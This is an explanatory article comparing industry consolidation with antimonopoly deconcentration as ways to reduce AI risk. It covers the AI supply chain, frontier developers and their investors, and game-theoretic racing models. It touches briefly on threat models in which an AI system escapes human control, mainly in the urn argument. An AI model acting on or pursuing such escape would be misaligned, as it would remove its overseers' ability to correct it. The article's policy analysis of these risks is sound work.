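# Consolidation versus Deconcentration as Remedies for AI Risk

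## The frontier AI industry and the two proposals to reshape it

Consolidation and deconcentration are rival proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence safer by changing the structure of the industry that builds it. Supporters of consolidation fear that a company afraid of falling behind its rivals may cut its safety work to keep up, so they want fewer independent decision-makers at the head of the field, or an agreement among the existing ones not to race. Supporters of deconcentration fear what a few companies can do to everyone else, so they want control over AI spread among more firms, or want the law to take away a dominant firm's power over those who depend on it.

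Advocates of consolidation worry mostly about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes very large harm, for example if people lose control of a system or an attacker uses one to kill on a mass scale or bring down computer networks. Antimonopoly writers worry about high prices, dependence on a single supplier and the political influence that comes with great wealth. Some people in both camps also fear power concentration, in which a small group uses its control of AI to gain more economic, political or military power than others can check.

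When describing the industry, safety researchers usually count the companies that train the most capable models, while antimonopoly scholars tend to start from the whole supply chain.

### The AI stack

People in the industry call that supply chain the AI stack. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) used accounts from investors and industry analysts to divide it into four layers. From the bottom up, these are chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and each layer runs on the one beneath it.

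The chips are mostly graphics processors, which were first designed for drawing images and suit AI because they do many calculations at once. Cloud companies buy them in large numbers, house them in data centres and rent out access to them. Model developers rent this computing power to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it makes good predictions from its training data. Applications are the products that people use.

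Narechania and Sitaraman use ChatGPT to illustrate how the layers fit together. In their example, the application drew on OpenAI's model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on processors designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only company that makes the lithography machines for the smallest chips.

Most leading AI developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access through a programming interface. Customers send requests and receive answers but never hold the model itself. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, alter and run on their own hardware.

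### Who is at the frontier

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In December 2026 three stand out: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on 3 December using the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparison over several years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368.

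Beyond those three, the list depends on who draws it up. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counted four substantive sellers of closed models in its review of 2025. The usual fourth name is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in 2026. The Open Markets Institute's *envisioning and governing ai in the public interest* lists six companies as leading the change: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. That list reflects power over the industry. Microsoft and Amazon train models, but much of their influence comes from the data centres, customers and money that other developers rely on.

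Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, and the best of them are Chinese. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on another Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open. Raschka measured the gap in days by finding the first day on which a public closed model had matched each open model's score. The strongest open model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days. Earlier open models also trailed the closed leaders, Meta's Llama 3.1 by 71 days in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled American companies in January 2025, by 130 days.

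Other measures mostly show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The lag is longer for hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from half a year earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, by accident or otherwise. All of these figures compare released models, and Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

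### Who supplies and part-owns the leading developers

Google develops models, designs chips and sells cloud computing. Anthropic and OpenAI are younger and rent much of their computing power from companies that have also invested in them.

Anthropic's ties are better documented because it went public on 19 November 2026 and had to disclose them. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, from the final prospectus, that Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted all of them. Neither company has a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as "primarily strategic business partners", and the shares generally gain a vote only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A company organised by the seven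 co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder business, and a trust of financially disinterested trustees can elect most of the board.

The chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also joined Google and Microsoft in a $26 billion private purchase of non-voting stock alongside the public sale. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

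Anthropic also pays its backers. Lichtenberg reports that it has committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for. Many customers buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic told investors that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

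OpenAI has relied longest on Microsoft, its early backer and for years its main cloud supplier. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Other suppliers have since invested too. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Amazon received roughly 5% of OpenAI for its money, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have now each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are each other's closest rivals.

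### Horizontal concentration and vertical integration

"Concentration" can mean two things here. Horizontal concentration means that few firms share one layer of the stack, as in cloud computing. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26% of a $168 billion world market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Amazon lost three points over the year and Google gained three, but the three companies' joint share only fell from 62% to 61%. The model layer has more contenders. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, called it more competitive than the cloud and chip layers, though he described even its newer firms as "well-resourced juggernauts".

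Vertical integration means one firm owns several layers. Google designs its own AI chips, runs the third-largest cloud, trains Gemini and builds Gemini into products it already sells to businesses and the public.

A company can dominate one layer of the industry without being vertically integrated, or vice versa. ASML has no competitors in its part of the chip layer, but it trains no frontier models and runs no cloud. SpaceX has only 3% of the cloud market, but since buying xAI it has owned both computing capacity and a model developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to expand into lower layers, and Synergy now counts both among the world's top 20 cloud providers, with about 2% and 1% of the market respectively.

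Amazon's stake in Anthropic is harder to classify. The two are not strictly vertically integrated, because Amazon does not own or control Anthropic. But Amazon profits from renting it computing power, reselling its models and holding its shares, while also selling models of its own. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. According to Lichtenberg, she told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

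### What makes a remedy structural

A structural remedy changes which firms exist or what businesses they may own, while a conduct rule governs how existing firms behave. The American government's 1956 settlement with AT&T, then the national telephone monopoly, included both (Corrigan, 2025, *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*). The conduct rule required AT&T to license its patents for free, and the structural remedy barred it from every industry except telecommunications. A law requiring AI developers to test their models before release would be a conduct rule, regardless of how many developers there were.

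Supporters of consolidation have proposed several ways to restructure the industry. A merger would combine two or more frontier developers, or their most advanced work, in one organisation. A single project would put all frontier training in one body, under one or more governments. Limits on entry, such as requiring a licence to train a very powerful model, would keep the number of developers from growing.

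The antimonopoly proposals aim instead to deconcentrate the industry. A break-up would split a dominant company into independent ones. Structural separation would ban a firm in one layer of the stack from owning businesses in a layer that depends on it. For instance, a cloud company could not own a model developer. Public-utility regulation would place duties on an essential provider in advance, such as equal access, fair prices and limits on its lines of business. Of these duties, only the limits on lines of business are structural in the strict sense. Legal scholars treat all three remedies as part of one field, the law of networks, platforms and utilities, and propose them as a package.

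Agreements between rivals fall somewhere in the middle. One example is an agreement on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The frontier developers would remain separate firms with the same owners and would still compete for customers, but they would decide together how fast to advance. Competitors who agree to hold back risk breaking antitrust law, the laws against monopolies and collusion. The 2026 slowdown proposals therefore led to a fight over an antitrust exemption, a law that would shield specified agreements between competitors from liability.

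### The people and bodies in the dispute

The case for fewer developers developed mainly among AI safety researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman wrote an early mathematical model of an AI race, which later writers have relied on heavily. OpenAI adopted a version of the idea in its 2018 charter, promising that if a safety-minded project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, has relied on the idea of a "race to the top", the claim that rivals copy a leading firm's safety practices to win staff, customers and trust.

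Most people on the antimonopoly side are lawyers and policy advocates. Tejas Narechania, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued before the ChatGPT boom that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. His co-author Ganesh Sitaraman teaches law at Vanderbilt University and directs a policy centre there. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, subtitled its 2023 survey of the field *Confronting Tech Power*. The Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, wants to restructure the AI stack, using railroads, telecommunications and utilities as models.

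Jack Corrigan, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also wants more competition, but for the sake of American innovation and national security. Corrigan worries about a "digital monoculture", in which a handful of developers build nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses.

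## Why fewer developers might mean less racing

The argument for having fewer frontier developers is about racing, which means cutting safety work to get ahead of a rival or keep up with one. Safety work takes time and money that a developer could spend on making its models stronger. Being first is very valuable, and each developer fears that a less careful one will win if it holds back. So each cuts its safety work a little, even if all would rather not, and the others respond with cuts of their own. If competition causes these cuts, having fewer developers should reduce them.

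The tradeoff between safety work and a developer's other work is clearest in computing power. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that a developer uses the same chips to serve customers, make its models more capable and study safety, so giving more to one use leaves less for the others.

There is good evidence that developers fear someone worse will win the race. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The same fear drove the American atomic bomb project. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay. They think the government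 put speed first partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb.

The value of being first is harder to establish. RAND, an American research institute, describes two views of an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or beat people at a wide range of mental work. One is that rivals invest and imitate, so the lead wears away, and the other is that AGI could let a leader stay ahead permanently. If a lead fades, a developer has less reason to cut corners to get it.

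### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely. The losers' safety levels don't affect this probability, because the losers never finish building their AI.

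A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A disaster gives everybody 0. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The width μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution. If μ is 4, teams' capabilities can differ by up to four points, so skimping on precautions will rarely decide the race. If μ is close to 0, the teams are about equally capable and the outcome depends almost entirely on skimping.

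Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams face the same problem. They therefore choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

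If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. This increase does not depend on the number of rivals. With more rivals, the team is less likely to be near the front, but the front is also more crowded, and the two effects cancel. If the team wins, its AI works with probability s, so its expected value to the team is s. If a rival wins, the rival's AI works with the same probability, but its expected value to the team is s(1 − e). Winning is therefore worth se more to the team than losing, and the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ.

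The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster, but only if this team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

The paper's formula holds while μ is less than ne. Above that point, every team takes full precautions. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and face an 80% chance.

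The derivation also explains why the number of teams matters. An extra rival reduces what a team expects to lose by cutting corners, while the reward for doing so stays at εse/μ. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning has little reason to worry about the safety of an AI that it will probably never finish.

Because n and e appear only as a product, halving the enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model to firms that promise in advance to share any extraordinary profits from AI, which is another way to reduce rivalry.

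### When everybody knows who is ahead

Now suppose that all capabilities are public, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will leave the leader alone as long as

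s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader can raise its safety level only to Δ/e without falling behind. If e = 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 has a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so adding teams shrinks that gap and makes the leader less safe. When μ is no greater than e, the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

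| Teams | Chance of disaster, no capabilities known | Chance of disaster, all capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The table sets μ and e to 1. Merging helps most when few teams remain. If no team knows its own or any other team's capability, going from five teams to four lowers the danger by five points, and going from three to two lowers it by 17.

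Knowledge makes things worse in every row, and the effect can be much larger at other settings. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, both take full precautions if neither knows any capability, and the danger is zero. The danger is 33% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows no capabilities sees only a modest chance that a small cut in precautions will decide the race, so it doesn't make one. When capabilities are public, a team that is just behind knows a small cut would win, and the leader has to cut first to stop it. Public knowledge also reveals which races are not close, but that doesn't help here because the teams would have taken full precautions without it.

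An extra team can make the race safer only when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, which measures how much capability matters, at 1, the paper's formula gives two teams a 56% chance of disaster and five teams 72%. At μ = 5 the order reverses, with 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. The risks are equal at a μ of about 3.8. When μ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. This exception is a weak argument against merging, since it appears only where the danger is already low. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to influence the number of teams.

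### The size of the lead

In the public case, risk depends on how far the leader is ahead of the second-place team, so counting teams is not enough to judge it. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and e is 1. The leader is ahead by 0.1, so it takes precautions of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

If the top two developers merge and the new company is only as capable as the stronger of them, its nearest rival is at 0.5, so the lead grows to 0.5 and the danger falls to 50%. If the lower two merge instead, two developers again remain, but the lead is still 0.1 and the danger is still 90%. The danger could even rise, because pooling their staff and computers might bring the merged company closer to the leader. If the merged company reached 0.95, the danger would be 95%.

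Breaking up the leader is worse still if both halves keep its knowledge and stay at 1.0. With no lead, neither can take any precautions without falling behind, so disaster is certain. If the break-up instead reduces both halves to 0.8, the old runner-up leads by 0.1 and the danger is 90%, as it was at the start.

The merger helps much less if there is also a foreign developer at 0.85, beyond the reach of domestic merger policy. This developer makes no difference before the merger, because it is in third place. After the top two merge, it becomes the runner-up, so the lead is only 0.15 and the danger is 85%. The merger then lowers the danger by five points instead of 40.

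A merger policy based only on the number of companies would treat the two mergers alike and leave out the foreign rival, although the best Chinese model is only about three months behind Anthropic's. Nobody knows how to convert three months into a value of Δ, so the example shows whether a merger raises or lowers the risk, but not by how much.

### Later models of racing

These results are harsh partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a model of two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. They added a parameter, decisiveness (m), which sets how reliably a lead turns into a win. At m = 0, luck decides the winner, and as m grows without limit, their model reduces to the earlier one.

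They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners helps only if it changes who wins. They also revised the finding about information, showing that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, the threshold is about m = 6, where a state that is ahead by a tenth of a point wins about 65% of the time. At lower values, even evenly matched states raise their precautions quickly. So if luck plays a large part in AI research, breaking up a leader could be much less disastrous than in the three-developer example.

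A wide lead can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled a race in which each side can wait to learn how to use a technology more safely. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the trailing side is not very capable, the trailing side waits until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing side is nearly as capable as the leader, it gambles on a risky version, and the shared danger falls once it catches up. Merging the top two developers could therefore leave a capable third developer desperate enough to take that gamble. They also found that making a technology safer can encourage rivals to use it more recklessly.

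Both of those models have only two players, and so does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which leaves races with more players for later work, so none of the three can directly test whether fewer developers are safer. Two papers from 2026 vary the number of developers.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

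The critical number also affects what governments should do with computing power. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer, because they use some of those resources for safety. Above the critical number, the same help makes the race more dangerous. Dziuda's preferred policy package limits the number of competitors and then supports those that remain.

Gan quantifies how the number of developers affects racing. Each developer in this model chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. Going slower gives safety knowledge time to build up, but a developer has reason not to slow down, because it considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates and might lose the commercial prize to a faster rival. Both pressures grow as more developers join.

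| Developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

Gan took the 75% for three developers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan also cites, give median estimates of catastrophe of 5 to 10%. The comparison between rows is more informative than the percentages themselves, but Gan removes a developer together with its computers. A real merger would pool the computers, which might speed up the merged company.

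In Gan's model, if three developers followed a common rule on research spending, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. Even if the rule could delay them by at most a year, the chance would fall to 47%, which is lower than the 53% for two developers that race. A common rule for all three developers therefore reduces the risk more in this model than removing one of them.

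Complete openness would slow developers to the same pace as the rule would. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would feel the full effect of the danger it added. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Still, the model provides an argument for openness, even though it otherwise supports having fewer rivals.

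Rivals may slow down even without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and it is in each firm's interest to keep pace with safety knowledge as long as the other does. At intermediate levels, either outcome can be an equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

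Their finding about information conflicts with the 2013 finding. If firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time, slowing down together becomes harder, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In a race that teams run only once, they can use information to see when cutting corners would benefit them. When firms repeatedly watch and respond to each other, they can also use it to catch cheating. Frontier developers release models every few months and follow each other closely, so the repeated version seems closer to their situation, at least until one of them thinks it is about to win for good.

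### Collective action and extra draws from the urn

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats racing as a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each has a reason not to. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, and lose little if they cooperate and a rival does not. They are also more likely to cooperate if they would gain little by taking advantage of a cooperative rival and if everyone suffers when nobody cooperates. Companies and governments can work on each of these conditions, for example by correcting exaggerated beliefs about a race, doing safety research jointly, or opening development to outside oversight.

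A smaller field would make some of this easier, since each company would have fewer rivals to watch and trust. But the argument doesn't require a smaller field, and it supports agreements between separate companies at least as well as it supports mergers.

Another argument for fewer projects applies even if no developer cuts corners. Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In this argument, each project to build very powerful AI is a separate draw. If each has an independent 10% chance of producing a system that escapes control, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with one project, 27% with three and 41% with five.

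The 2013 model leaves this out because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Gan includes it in one version by giving every developer a fixed amount of danger instead of dividing a fixed total among them. Developers may then slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one developer to five.

The urn argument is strongest if one bad system is enough to cause a disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If so, several careful developers might contain a careless one, and an extra draw could add protection as well as risk. The argument also assumes that developers fail independently. Those who use nearly identical methods will tend to fail in the same way, so a fifth project of the same kind adds less risk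 than an independent draw would. A single company that trains ten models also draws ten times, so the argument favours fewer dangerous training runs rather than fewer developers. A merger reduces those runs only if the merged company trains less than its parts did.

### Liability, reputation and regulation

Many industries compete fiercely and spend heavily on safety without a collapse in standards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of drug companies. A company that skimps on testing risks rejection by the regulator, enormous legal damages and a ruined reputation, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. The 2013 model leaves out these pressures, so only fear of disaster restrains a team.

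A regulator could make the number of teams irrelevant. Suppose the law requires every team to keep s at 0.8 or above. With μ and e at 1 and no capabilities known, two teams and five teams would both choose that minimum, and the danger would be 20% in either case.

Supporters of consolidation can answer that AI has no such regime yet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* itself makes this point, and adds that customers struggle to judge how safe an AI system is. Liability and reputation also work best when a court, a plaintiff and the company survive the harm, so they would do little to deter a developer from taking a small risk of a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

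Regulation can act earlier, but its effect depends on what it covers. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Developers respond by racing harder, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. Under a common rule on speed, the same 25% safety share gives a risk of about 4%.

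Critics of the big AI companies often agree that racing is dangerous but reject the industry's remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and calls the present contest between a few "unencumbered tech companies" a recipe for the worst outcomes. But Karpf thinks regulation shapes those incentives, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

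### The race to the top

Competition might also improve safety, which is the hope behind Anthropic's race to the top. In his fullest recent account of the idea, from November 2026, Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media. Published safety techniques also spread, because rivals can adopt them.

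The idea of a race to the top contradicts the assumption that precautions only put a developer at a disadvantage. If careful developers attract better researchers, some safety work adds to capability, and a team can do more of it without falling behind. This also requires rivals, because a recruit who dislikes one company's practices must have another to go to. A merger of every frontier developer would therefore end the race to the top along with the race to the bottom.

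Amodei does not claim that the strategy is enough. He calls the race to the bottom "very real" and admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, although "being ahead also accelerates the field". By the autumn of 2026 he was asking for legislation that would include speed limits. His evidence for the mechanism is mostly his own experience of hiring, and he runs a company that benefits if people believe it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

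Competition probably does most to raise safety standards for practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can point to a published safety policy, but hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether it tested a model for three weeks or six. A developer in a hurry would therefore save time on testing.

The formal models give some support to the idea that one company's restraint spreads. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. Gan estimates that when one of three developers cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop in risk is about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three.

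### What the winner does with its power

In the 2013 model, a team with no rivals takes full precautions because it has nobody to beat. The chance of disaster is then zero, so a monopoly is the ideal market by that measure. But any working AI counts as a success by that measure, even if its owner uses it to dominate everyone else.

When the enmity term e equals 1, each team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as a preference that affects only how recklessly the teams race. Their analysis leaves out the possibility that the teams are right. If one of them would use a powerful AI to seize control of a country, its victory would be a catastrophe however carefully it built the AI, and a merger that made its victory more likely would increase the danger.

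Supporters of consolidation can reply that losing control of a superhuman system would be irreversible, while courts, elections and rival institutions can still restrain a company that people run. This reply depends on those institutions staying strong enough to restrain a company with no equal.

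## Merging developers, single projects and licences

People who want fewer frontier developers have proposed three main approaches. A developer could drop out of the race and help a rival that is ahead. A government could combine the developers into a single project. Or the law could set licensing or testing requirements that few companies can meet. All three could leave a small group with more power, which worries some safety researchers as much as racing does.

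### A developer that gives way

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company feared that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the details to "case-by-case agreements" but suggested a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

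OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. In the 2013 racing model, a runner-up that drops out widens the leader's lead, which lets the leader take more precautions. The lead widens further if the runner-up hands over what it knows. The promise needs no new law and requires nothing of OpenAI until a rival is close to building AGI.

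OpenAI's charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is value-aligned or how likely it is to succeed, and OpenAI would lose its business if it judged generously. The charter also doesn't define "assisting", which could mean handing over chips, staff and model weights, or only giving advice. The trigger for assisting a rival is least clear when the race is closest. If three developers each had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, each could sincerely believe that it was ahead and that the others should give way.

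Only OpenAI made this promise, so if it stood aside for Anthropic today, Google would still be racing. In the charter, OpenAI also commits to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and helping one project finish first would concentrate power in that project.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Willison (2026) dates the charter to April 2018 and found its text unchanged since at least March 2019. It was still on the company's website in June 2026. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles for OpenAI without mentioning the promise. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compares the two documents and concludes that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding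 further", which sounds more like a joint pause than stepping aside.

OpenAI's leaders now argue against the result the promise would produce. Altman writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or power will be decentralised among people, and that the second is much better. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". This view suits a company that intends to keep competing. In the April principles, Altman also defends buying huge amounts of computing power and "vertically integrating to lower costs", which antimonopoly scholars regard as ways to concentrate power.

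### One project instead of several

A government could merge AI developers even if none volunteered. Advocates often call for a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. They define centralising as merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one project does pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. They use "western" to mean roughly "American", because they expect AGI to arrive before any developer outside the United States and China could build it.

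A single project would reduce domestic racing because it would have no domestic rival. Davidson and Hadshar expect the reduction to be modest, because they compare the single project with several regulated ones. Regulation could slow racing between companies, and teams inside a single project might still race each other. A single project would also end any race to the top and remove the companies' motive to scrutinise each other's systems.

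A single project could either increase or reduce racing with China. The larger the American lead, the longer the United States could, without being overtaken, pause between human-level AI and much more powerful systems, which is when Davidson and Hadshar think safety work matters most. Pooling all western chips might speed up the project and so reduce racing later. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might also make the project slower than the companies it replaced. Even with a larger lead, a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

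The effect on information security is also uncertain. A single national project would leave thieves fewer targets and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and if it grew large enough it might be harder to defend than the companies it replaced. One author gives the example of a government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000. An attacker would then have more than three times as many people to bribe, threaten or deceive.

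A single project would clearly concentrate power more, for three reasons. It would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The rest of the world would get worse access to advanced AI, because a project without rivals has less reason to sell its best systems cheaply and soon. The project would also be closer to the government, since a President can give more attention to one project than to five.

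The government could limit the damage by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, requiring it to publish its risk analyses, and barring it from political lobbying or investing in the media. But the project would follow these rules only as long as the policy lasted, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive. Davidson and Hadshar have seen no plan that would reliably constrain the project once it became very powerful.

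They tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good, and they warn against confidence in either direction. They think regulation could handle much of the racing between domestic developers and the government could protect several projects from theft, so the gains from merging look small compared with the extra concentration of power. They also think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A well-regulated group of companies would be safer than an unaccountable monopoly, but an accountable single project might be safer than a badly regulated group.

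Davidson and Hadshar also reject the argument that one project is inevitable because training costs keep rising. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Rising costs therefore favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one.

### Objections to their conclusion

Readers challenged this conclusion in the comments, and the authors replied to many of them. The longest exchange was about the urn argument, in which every extra project is another chance of building a system that escapes control. A commenter argued that attack is easier than defence, so if a careful developer finishes three months before a careless one, its AI may not be able to protect anybody once the careless one finishes.

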